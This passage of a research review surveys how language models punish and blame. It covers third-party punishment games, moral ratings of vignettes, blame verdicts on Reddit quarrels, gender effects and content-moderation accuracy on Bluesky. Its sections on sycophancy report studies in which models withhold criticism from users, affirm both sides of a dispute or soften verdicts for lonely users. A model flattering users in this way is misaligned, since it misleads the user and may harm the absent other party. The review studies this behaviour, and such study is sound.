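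The prompt's sample answer makes the result harder to interpret. It showed an unpleasant feeling (−33) after seeing the split, a decision to punish, and a pleasant feeling (+24) afterwards, the same pattern that the researchers later treated as a sign of emotion. The prompt without questions about feelings also used punishment as its example, so that choice cannot explain the difference in results between the two prompts. But the example may have increased punishment in both, much as the fifteen-year sentence in the prompt for the Chinese cases may have made those sentences longer.

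Another problem is that people reported their first feeling before they saw the price, while the models saw the split and the price together, then wrote their feelings and decision in a single line. A reasoning model could have decided before writing that line and then supplied feelings to match, in which case the feelings would predict the decision very well without having caused it.

This objection also applies to the claim in the paper's title that models "prioritise emotion over cost". The researchers trained a program to predict each decision from the split, the price and the reported feelings, and estimated how much each input contributed to the prediction. The feelings contributed about 35% for people and 65% for o3-mini, and the price contributed 31% for people and 27% for o3-mini. If o3-mini chose which feelings to report to fit its decision, the 65% is weak evidence of what drove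 the decision.

The differences between models also fit the emotional explanation badly. If reporting a feeling makes punishment more likely by strengthening the feeling's influence, the effect should be largest in models whose reported feelings and decisions are most closely linked. But the link was closest in o3-mini, which had the smallest increase in punishment, and weakest in GPT-3.5, which had by far the largest. The two DeepSeek models were in between on both measures. Four models are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers could reply that emotion was already influencing o3-mini before anyone asked about it.

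The comparison with people is a reasonable starting point, since there is good evidence that anger leads people to punish. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023) cites experiments in which making people angry increased how often they punished. But putting a feeling into words does not always make people harsher. In the paper's own experiment, people punished less when they could communicate their emotions to others, while expressing them privately did not have this effect.

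A related experiment let GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o express emotion about unfair splits. Shandong University's *Professor Li Jianbiao's Team Makes New Breakthroughs in Collaborative Research* (2025) reports that the way the models expressed emotion changed how they punished, but that the researchers identified the models' grasp of fairness norms as the core mechanism. This is closer to the rival explanation that a prompt about feelings makes a norm more prominent.

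Researchers could next give the models the arithmetic task. They could also ask a model to rate how fair the split is, without mentioning feelings. If that raised punishment as much as the question about feelings does, emotion would not be needed to explain the increase. Either way, asking about feelings can make a model's decision harsher, which matters to anyone writing a prompt that asks for a sanction.

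### Why the game cannot measure proportion

The observer can only do nothing or take everything the divider has. At 16:14, the divider has kept one point more than an equal share and loses 16, which is 16 times the excess. At 20:10, the divider has kept five extra points and loses 20, only 4 times the excess. The penalty also doesn't make the outcome more equal, because a 16:14 split becomes 0:14.

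An observer who thinks a 16:14 split deserves a small fine has no way to impose one. Many of the people who let the split stand may have disapproved of it but thought that losing everything was too harsh a penalty. The game measures only how often a model punishes, so it cannot show whether the model would choose punishments in proportion to the wrong. It also cannot show whether models rate small wrongs as almost as bad as large ones, which is a question for studies of moral ratings.

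Some games for people do measure whether punishment is proportionate to the unfairness. In *Recognition of Social Rule Violation in "Deficit Syndrome" Schizophrenia*, the observer could spend any amount in steps of half a unit, and each half unit moved one unit from the divider to the other player. After an 8:2 split, spending 1.5 units would move three and leave both players with five. A model that spent 5 units on every unequal split would fail to distinguish small wrongs from large ones.

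A model may use only a few points on a graded scale. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, for example, the models gave only 0 or 15 of the 30 cents available.

The models also lose no real money when they pay to punish. The people did receive real money, though not much. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, and an observer who never paid to punish would have earned 6 yuan over the 60 rounds. The models' prompt gave the same amounts in dollars, which are worth more, so a model that took the story literally would have had more reason than the people to save its money.

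The lack of real stakes may explain some of the models' readiness to punish, but imaginary costs can still influence a model, as o3-mini's results show. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports a similar effect in a game about sharing points. Twelve of the OpenAI models it tested favoured players with the same group label, but when the models could keep points for themselves, their median favouritism fell from about 6 points to about 2.

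### Graded punishment in newer experiments

Two studies from 2026 used a different game with graded punishment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, or 1.6 points to the group as a whole. Because contributors get back less than they put in, players are tempted to let others contribute. After each round, players can spend up to 10 points on punishing each of the others, and every point spent removes three from the target.

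Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but no model matched people's contributions at the end of the game.

Among people, the chance to punish helps sustain contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it slightly reduced the models' contributions instead. Most models directed more punishment at the highest contributors, and only the model with 32 billion parameters leaned towards punishing low contributors. People sometimes punish generous players too, often in retaliation for earlier punishment. Retaliation can't explain the models' behaviour, because the pattern was present in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The wording of the sanction did not explain it either. A researcher who counted only how often these models punished might mistake them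 for strict enforcers of cooperation.

Bin Tareaf also tested the models' sensitivity to losing points in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder who rejects an unfair offer gives up points to punish the proposer. In a variant, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so accepting was better only for offers above 40. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, switched from rejecting to accepting at that threshold, and three showed no threshold. Like the results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, this suggests that training in reasoning makes models more responsive to how much they lose by punishing.

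### Generous givers

Models can be generous in similar games. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) had ten models decide how much to give another player, and four were consistently more generous than people. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2026) describes an "altruistic" pattern in which a model proposing a split gives away considerably more than half.

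A model can be generous as a giver and still severe as an observer. If it follows a strict rule of equal sharing, it would give more than most people do and also punish others who gave less. But that rule can't explain giving away much more than half. Generosity in one role is also weak evidence of mercy in another.

GPT-3.5's willingness to punish varied greatly with the set-up. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (2024) tested the advice it gave to a player who had received an offer in the ultimatum game. At low temperatures, the model almost never suggested rejecting the offer, even when the player would get 1 euro and the proposer 9. In the game with an observer, it punished 92% of much milder inequalities. The temperature was higher in that game, and GPT-3.5 was playing a human participant instead of giving advice. It also reported its feelings, which raised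 its punishment more than any other model's.

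## Rating wrongs and assigning blame in everyday life

The economic game did not show whether models regard small wrongs as nearly as bad as large ones. Psychologists usually study this by asking people to rate how wrong an act is, and several researchers have asked language models the same questions. Others have used real quarrels from an internet forum where people ask others to judge how they behaved.

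### Harm and disloyalty

Kirgis asked 21 models, the newest from spring 2025, to rate 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The vignettes and the human benchmark come from a 2015 survey of Americans. Both draw on moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each vignette describes one violation in a sentence. In one about care, a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, and in one about authority, a girl takes the car after curfew although her father has forbidden it.

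The models ranked the categories in roughly the same order as people. But on average they rated harm, unfairness and coercion as worse than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less bad. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Most models rated harmless oddities, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at about zero.

A single average would hide this pattern because the extra severity and the extra mildness would partly cancel out. A model with a mean signed error of zero could still be too harsh on a bully and too mild on an employee who mocks their company to its rivals.

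For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller and older ones. Models from the same company also tended to give similar ratings. Each company's later training, in which people or other models rate answers, may have shaped its models' moral ratings. But Kirgis did not compare any model before and after that training, so the pattern could also come from the text the models first learned from. He suggests that models may judge disloyalty mildly because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately encourage, but he did not test this. The benchmark was ten years old, so some of the gap may reflect changes in Americans' views since 2015.

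Averages can also hide how much a model's ranking depends on the order in which it sees the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which act was worse in pairs of vignettes from the same collection. They sorted the vignettes into six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders. When they averaged all the answers, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking or left the model without a consistent one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second from last in the other.

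This weakens Kirgis's results less than it may seem to. The vignettes at each level were fairly close in severity, so a small influence could change many of the choices. Kirgis showed the models one vignette at a time, so there was no order to reverse, and compared each rating with the human rating of the same act. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust any claim that models share a fixed hierarchy of values.

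### Changing one word

Models may also do well on published vignettes because their training data included them or very similar ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by rewording 30 published items slightly, but in ways that greatly changed their meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change.

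| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats instead of stray cats | −2.8 to +1.2 | −4.0 to −1.6 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "Shave" instead of "shame" | −2.9 to +0.5 | −3.9 to −3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | A mosquito instead of a neighbour | −2.4 to +1.2 | −3.5 to −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "Rightfully" instead of "wrongfully" | +2.6 to −1.4 | +3.9 to +3.8 |

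Across all 30 items, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million answers from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to people than ordinary Llama, at 1.25. People's ratings and the models' correlated at 0.97 or higher on the original items, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

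The instructions warned both people and models that the strange wordings were not mistakes, so a model had little reason to take "an elderly mosquito" for a slip and rate the act the writer probably meant. A high correlation on well-known items is therefore weak evidence that a model would judge a new case as people do, particularly if the new case resembles a familiar one but differs in a fact that matters. This applies to Kirgis's vignettes too, because they had been in print for a decade. However, the models tested here are old and mostly small, and nobody has reported the same test on the models of 2026.

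The original items also show that a model can rank acts in much the same order as people and still judge wrongs much more harshly. Across all 30 items, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with people's at 0.99, but its average rating for the 14 wrongs is −3.86, compared with −2.75 for people. It also rated the 16 good deeds about 0.7 points higher than people did.

GPT-4o-mini also hardly distinguished small wrongs from large ones. People's average rating was −3.5 for shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage and −2.4 for shutting the lift door on a neighbour, while the model's ratings were −4.0 and −3.5. All its ratings of the fourteen wrongs fall within about half a point of each other. Averaging explains part of this. People disagree, so their average rarely gets near the end of the scale, while a model that gives almost the same answer every time can have an average there. But anyone who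 used the model's ratings to choose a penalty would treat rudeness in a lift almost as severely as a serious assault.

### Blaming the person who asks

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users reply with verdicts. Researchers like the forum because it offers thousands of real disputes that people have already judged. The person asking is a party to the dispute, like a manager who consults a chatbot about an employee.

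Much of the research builds on work by Myra Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these studies. One measured how often models endorsed the problematic actions that users described in posts. The other compared models with human commenters on behaviors such as validating the asker's feelings and avoiding direct criticism, and treated the difference as sycophancy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that when Cheng and colleagues presented disputes from opposing sides, models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases.

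Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on the AI. After a quarrel, such an act would naturally be an apology, so a model that wrongly excuses the user may harm the other person, who took no part in the conversation.

Newer models still excuse many people whom the forum condemns. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used 1,892 posts in which the top human comment blamed the asker. GPT-5.6 Terra blamed the asker in 949 of these posts (50%), Gemini 3.7 Flash in 52%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 46%, and Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, in only 18%.

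These figures exaggerate the models' leniency because the collection includes only posts whose top comment blamed the asker. Anyone who disagrees with the top comment can only be milder, so even ordinary people will look lenient. Isley and colleagues showed 100 of the posts to 200 Americans, who thought the asker was in the wrong only 62% of the time. Llama's 18% is too low to be explained by how the posts were selected, but the gap between the other three models and the forum may be due as much to the forum's severity as to the models' leniency.

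### The same quarrel, told by someone else

Comparing a model with itself avoids the need for a human benchmark. Li and colleagues first asked seven models to comment on the narrator's actions in 200 posts from the forum, as if the narrator were a third party, and took the majority verdict from five versions of the question. Then they sent each post alone, as a user would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its earlier critical judgments when it received the post alone, GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. It was much rarer for models to criticize the narrator only when they received the post alone.

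In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet, pushes the others to convict, and is delighted with the 18-year sentence. A model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal when judging the juror as a third party, but when replying to the juror, it said that the experience must have been surprising and that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

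However, Li and colleagues changed two things at once. The second time, the narrator was the user and the prompt didn't ask the model to evaluate anyone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that removing the instruction can have a large effect by itself. They gave posts from early 2025 to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, the models put all the blame on the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When the prompt contained only the post, they did so in 9.2% of cases and reached no verdict in 21%. The posts were in the first person both times.

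A good part of the gap that Li and colleagues found may come from how the models interpreted the task. Similarly, a friend who hears about a quarrel may offer sympathy, but answer much more bluntly if asked directly who was wrong.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the instruction the same and changed the narration. Retelling the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits to the text. But rewriting them in the first person without the forum's jargon changed 21.3%, so most of the effect may come from making the text look less like a forum post. When the posts were in the third person, the models blamed one person less often, whether the narrator or the other party, and blamed both or neither more often.

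The models were more likely to put all the blame on narrators who said they didn't think they had done anything wrong. Over the whole collection, adding such a statement increased sole blame on the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and adding a statement that most people thought the narrator had overreacted increased it by 4.3 points. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four put all the blame on him.

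Isley and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether models favour the user. They compared replies to a first-person post with replies to a version of it about "Person A". Each pair scored 1 if the model put less blame on the user than on Person A, 0 if it put more, and ½ if it reached the same conclusion about both. A model that treats the two alike averages 0.5. For example, a model that reached the same conclusion in 80 of 100 pairs, was milder to the user in 15 and was harsher in 5 would score (80 × ½ + 15) / 100 = 0.55.

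GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The first three excused about half of the askers whom the forum's top commenters blamed, but they would apparently have excused a stranger in the same position just as readily. Their leniency relative to the forum seems to come from how they judge the conduct rather than from a tendency to please the person asking.

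There are two reasons for caution. The scoring ignored differences of degree as long as both replies found the same act wrong. In one pair scored as equal, a model told the user flatly that calling a friend's opinion stupid was wrong, but described Person A as only slightly wrong. More importantly, the version about Person A is still the asker's account and contains only the facts the asker chose to mention. A model can treat "I" and "Person A" alike and still favor whichever side tells the story, as Cheng and colleagues' finding about opposing sides suggests.

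### Lonely users

Li and colleagues ran a second comparison that avoids the problem of the missing instruction. They sent the posts as a user would, with or without a note about how the user had been feeling lately. The note was in the system prompt, the background instructions that a model reads before the conversation. Any difference between the results with and without the note must come from the note.

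A note telling the model that the user had been lonely raised the share of critical judgments it withheld by 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. Since even joy had an effect, much of the change may come from drawing attention to feelings of any sort, with loneliness adding perhaps five points. Models differed widely. The notes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate by 17 to 25 points. They had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though its rate rose by 16 points when the user mentioned distress in conversation. In the economic game, by contrast, asking models about their own feelings was associated with more punishment.

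Whether this is a fault depends on what a lonely user needs. A thoughtful friend might have good reasons to postpone criticizing someone in distress. But a chatbot may not get another chance to raise the subject, and the user's sadness doesn't lessen the wrong done to the other person in the quarrel.

A comment can be gentle in tone and still judge someone to be in the wrong. Isley and colleagues studied "receptiveness", the habit of showing that one understands another person's view while disagreeing with it. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict, and it succeeded in about 98% of cases. The rewritten comments scored much higher on the usual measures of sycophancy, even though they still told the asker that they were wrong. Some of the sycophancy found in earlier studies may therefore have been politeness.

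Participants preferred the receptive versions, rating them 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than the original human comments, and thought the asker would be more likely to listen to them. This was also true of participants who thought the asker was in the wrong. However, participants were only predicting what the asker would do, and nobody checked whether receptive criticism leads to more apologies.

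Telling the models to be receptive made them more lenient. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and then revised only its manner, the scores were only 0.48 and 0.50. The order probably matters because the model then has a written verdict to preserve when it revises.

### Men and women in the same quarrel

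The other party can also influence the verdict. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts in which at least 70% of the forum's commenters agreed on a verdict. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female poster and male or female other party. Four models then judged the poster.

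| Model | Swaps that changed the verdict | Odds of blame if the poster is a woman | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman | Net shift in women's favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 6.3% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 5.2 |

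All four models were more lenient toward women who posted, and considerably harsher on posters whose quarrel was with a woman. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree is worth the rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

As in the economic game, the odds make the effect look larger than it is. The models excused the poster in 75% to 96% of posts, and in most of them a change of sex would not have altered the verdict. The last column gives a better idea of how many verdicts would change.

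Changing one partner's sex also changes whether the couple is gay or heterosexual, which might explain some of the effect. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic partners. The odds of blame were still 2.1 to 4.2 times as high when the other party was a woman. When asked to rate the other party, the models rated women as more reasonable, more sympathetic and more harmed than men in the same position, by roughly a third to half a point on a ten-point scale.

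Without human verdicts on the rewritten posts, it is hard to say whether the models are more biased than people or equally biased. But the result suggests a gap in sentencing research, because experiments that vary only the defendant's sex, like those on shop theft in Poland, would not detect a bias that depends mostly on the victim's sex.

### Reporting a friend

People are often lenient with those close to them, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas (2026)* tested whether models are too. In each of its 1,296 prompts, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

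The models predicted that people would report about half of the crimes, fewer when the culprit was close to them and more when the crime was serious. But the models judged that reporting was right for over 90% of the crimes, and answered that they would report about as many themselves. In one case, a best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh responsibility, but when asked what people do, it answered that they stay silent out of loyalty.

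The models' decisions also became slightly less strict as the relationship grew closer. This fits Kirgis's finding that models give loyalty less weight than people do. The difference need not come from ignorance, since the same models can describe how loyalty affects people.

The experiment does not show how much harsher the models are than people, because the figure of about a half for people is the models' own prediction. The only human check was a pilot in which four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions differed from the annotators' answers by about 23 percentage points on average. A model also has no relationship with a brother at stake, so its answer to "Do you report?" may be better understood as advice than as a decision. If a user asked whether to turn in a brother, the models would probably say yes.

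### The user's profession

In the forum posts, users want a favourable verdict on their own behaviour. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested whether the user's identity affects ratings even when the user has nothing at stake. In 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a user with one of twenty professions talked about their work in neutral terms, then asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it was to do something such as kill, cheat or break the law.

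Profession affected both models' ratings of all ten acts. For breaking the law, the gap between the professions with the highest and lowest average ratings was 36.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 21.7 for Gemini. Both models tended to rate breaking the law as more wrong for debt collectors and repossession agents than for community organisers, and for some professions GPT-4.1-mini rated it as worse than killing. A casino pit boss, whose job includes catching cheats, got the highest rating for cheating from GPT-4.1-mini and the second highest from Gemini.

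These shifts seem to reflect assumptions about context more than flattery. "Breaking the law" is vague, and a model may interpret it as theft when the user is a repossession agent and as an unauthorised protest when the user is a community organiser. Testing more detailed descriptions of acts would show whether the effect persists when less is left to interpretation. Fourie and colleagues had no condition without a profession, because the models attributed one to the user anyway. Without this baseline, the results do not show which users received unusually harsh or lenient ratings. Both models are small, and neither reasoned before answering.

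Gemini's rating for killing, by contrast, averaged 99.5 and barely changed with the profession. The forum verdicts were also most stable when the case was clear. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, changes to the wording and narration overturned 54% of verdicts that blamed nobody, but only 9% of those that blamed the other party.

When an act is plainly wrong and someone asks for a verdict, a model's leniency therefore seems to depend mainly on the act. In those conditions, the best models of 2026 judge a user much as they would judge a stranger. In doubtful cases, the asker's mood or job can change the answer, and so can the sex of the person they quarrelled with. But the largest difference in these experiments came from whether the prompt asked for a judgment. A user who wants an honest opinion would do well to ask for a verdict outright and include the other person's side of the story.

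## Content moderation: removing more or less than people would

Content moderators decide whether a post breaks the rules and, if it does, what to do about it. This second decision doesn't arise when a Reddit forum judges someone's behavior in a quarrel, because nothing further happens to that person. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a paper on fighting abuse on social networks, lists possible responses from the least intrusive upwards, starting with no action, a strike on the author's record and a warning. Removing the post is a harsher penalty than any of these, and banning the author is harsher still.

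Language models already do some content moderation. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would use them for a second opinion on some content. In August, TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems.

Most research measures only the first decision, whether to flag a post. A model is too strict if it over-flags, meaning it flags posts that the people used as the benchmark would leave up. It is too lenient if it misses posts they would flag. Many models make both errors.

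### Asking about features instead of rules

One explanation for over-flagging is the way developers collect training data. To teach a program to enforce a rule against obscene comments, they might ask people which comments contain obscene language, train the program on the answers, and treat every comment it picks out as a violation. This assumes that people who see obscene language in a comment would also say the comment breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found it was wrong.

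The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in clothing or high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people judged every item in each of two conditions. In the first condition, people did not see the code and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three. In the second, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked out the features that justified their answer.

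The questions about features produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The effect was weakest for comments, the setting most like content moderation. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments, compared with 38% of individual meals.

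Telling people in the first condition more about the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. Asking people in the second condition whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it broke the code, made no significant difference either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a wrong accusation can harm someone in a way that a wrong description would not.

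Part of the gap may come from simple mistakes. People in the first condition had three chances to report a violation. If they wrongly report a feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5% if they make mistakes at the same rate on a single question about the rule. Such mistakes could explain much of the gap for clothing and comments, but probably not a gap of 20 points.

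The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on each set of answers and compared their output on new items with people's judgments about the rules. The classifiers trained on features were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations in all four settings. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, training on judgments about the rule improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model. The results for comments varied a good deal between runs.

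### Whether language models make the same mistake

These were small classifiers, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with language models. Researchers could easily do so by asking a model whether each comment contains obscene language, asking it in a separate conversation whether the comment breaks a rule against obscene language, and comparing the answers.

The closest evidence is mixed. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that models, like people, consider both the wording of a rule and its purpose when they judge violations, which suggests that they do more than check for certain features. But in *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation under changing rules, GPT-4o mini seems to have only checked for a feature. It marked a text as unsafe because it contained an insult, and wrongly stated that the rules prohibited insults. GPT-4o and Claude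 3.7 Sonnet correctly applied the same rules, which permitted insults.

A model's severity can also depend on how many rules it sees at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a test in which models judged 500 scenarios, with either the full set of rules or only one rule in the prompt. The models were less likely to judge a rule broken when the prompt included the other rules. A platform that checks each rule separately may therefore get stricter judgments on each one, as well as more chances for a false alarm.

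### What detailed rules changed on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four groups of 1,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements. Flagging a post here means deciding that it needs a label such as "nudity", "rude" or "threat". Bluesky allows consensual adult content that carries the right label, so flagged posts are not always removed.

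The shortest instructions given to the models defined each label in one sentence and totaled 242 words. Longer versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind the rules, or detailed rules about what each label covers, or both.

With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate. The guidelines also reduced it for most models, but by less. Much of the detail in the rules consists of exceptions that a model couldn't infer from the short definitions. For example, Bluesky doesn't count crude language as "rude" if it expresses exasperation at a situation, or dark humour as a "threat" if the author clearly doesn't mean it.

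The models more likely flagged less because they had learned the exceptions than because of the effect that Balagopalan and colleagues found. A bare label names a feature, but even the short definitions specified what a post "shall not contain", so they were rules too.

Majumdar and colleagues report each system's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, and its recall, the share of violations that it caught. These figures make it possible to work out roughly what happened to the 1,000 random posts when the models had the full instructions. About 24 of the posts were violations according to the annotators. (The paper also gives a figure of 2.7%, but 2.4% fits the other results better.)

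| System | Posts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34 | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38 | 16 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45 | 14 | 31 | 10 |
| Bluesky's service | 3 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

All four models flagged more posts than the annotators did, but missed at least a third of the violations. Gemini flagged almost the same number as the annotators, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's service flagged no posts wrongly in this sample, but missed seven out of eight violations.

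Like an absolute error, the paper's main score, F1, does not show whether a model is too strict or too lenient. It combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so GPT-5.6's precision of 0.31 and recall of 0.58 give an F1 of about 0.41. A model with those two values swapped would have the same F1 but would flag only about 13 posts, roughly half as many as the annotators did.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with ten earlier Bluesky decisions for each label and ten harmless posts. When the examples were typical of their label, Gemini did about as well as it had with the rules, but Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 flagged 71 and 78 of the random posts. When the researchers chose examples that resembled the post under review, several models became extremely strict. Llama 4 flagged 49% of random posts and Gemma 3 flagged 55%, often for rudeness. Superficial resemblance to posts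 that broke the rules seems to have been enough for a post to be flagged. Examples also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower.

### When people clear what the platform flagged

The annotators disagreed with Bluesky as well as with the models. Of the posts that Bluesky's service had labelled, the annotators flagged about 84% and Gemini about 92%, so Gemini was more lenient than the platform but stricter than the annotators. Of the similar posts that Bluesky had not labelled, the annotators flagged 35% and Gemini about 38%.

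The annotators are not an ideal benchmark either. They were researchers, not professional moderators, and they saw each post without the conversation around it. A reply that looks harmless on its own may be part of a harassment campaign, so Bluesky may have been right about some of the posts the annotators cleared.

Users, professional moderators and AI systems may also apply different standards. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, asked 863 registered users of an American publisher's comment section to judge real uncivil comments, including personal attacks and hate speech. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Their decisions were closer to those of the platform's AI system than to those of its professional moderators, so an AI that copied the moderators more closely might have agreed less with users. *The Gray Area* (2026) studied cases on which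 Reddit moderators disagreed with each other and found that language models struggle with them too.

Some posts have no obvious right answer. One in the Bluesky study reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat, while Qwen3.5 labelled it a political opinion. When another user wrote "Kill it with fire!" about the government, Qwen labelled the post a threat and Gemma did not flag it. Neither model was consistently stricter. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, two of the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

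### Why most removals can be wrong

Few posts break the rules, so even a fairly accurate model can remove more posts wrongly than rightly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and a model flags all 20 but also 5% of the other 980, which is 49 posts. If the platform removes everything the model flags, it takes down 69 posts, 49 of which (71%) broke no rule.

The same model would have high precision in a test where half of the posts are violations. It would flag 525 of 1,000 posts, and only 25 of those flags, about 5%, would be wrong. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of violations in the test.

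GPT-5.6's results on Bluesky follow this pattern. Among posts that the platform had labelled, where violations were common, 87% of its flags were correct. Among random posts, only 31% of its flags were correct, even though it wrongly flagged just 3% of the harmless ones. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025. At the same rates, GPT-5.6 would have wrongly flagged about 35 million of them and missed about 11 million violations.

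Getting the error rate low enough is hard. For 90% of removals to be correct in the invented example, the model could wrongly flag at most two of the 980 harmless posts, about 0.2%. A platform could require more certainty before flagging, but it would then miss more violations. It could also have people check the flagged posts and make the final decision. They would read 69 posts instead of 1,000, so a model can save a lot of work even if most of its flags are wrong.

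### Harmful posts that models miss

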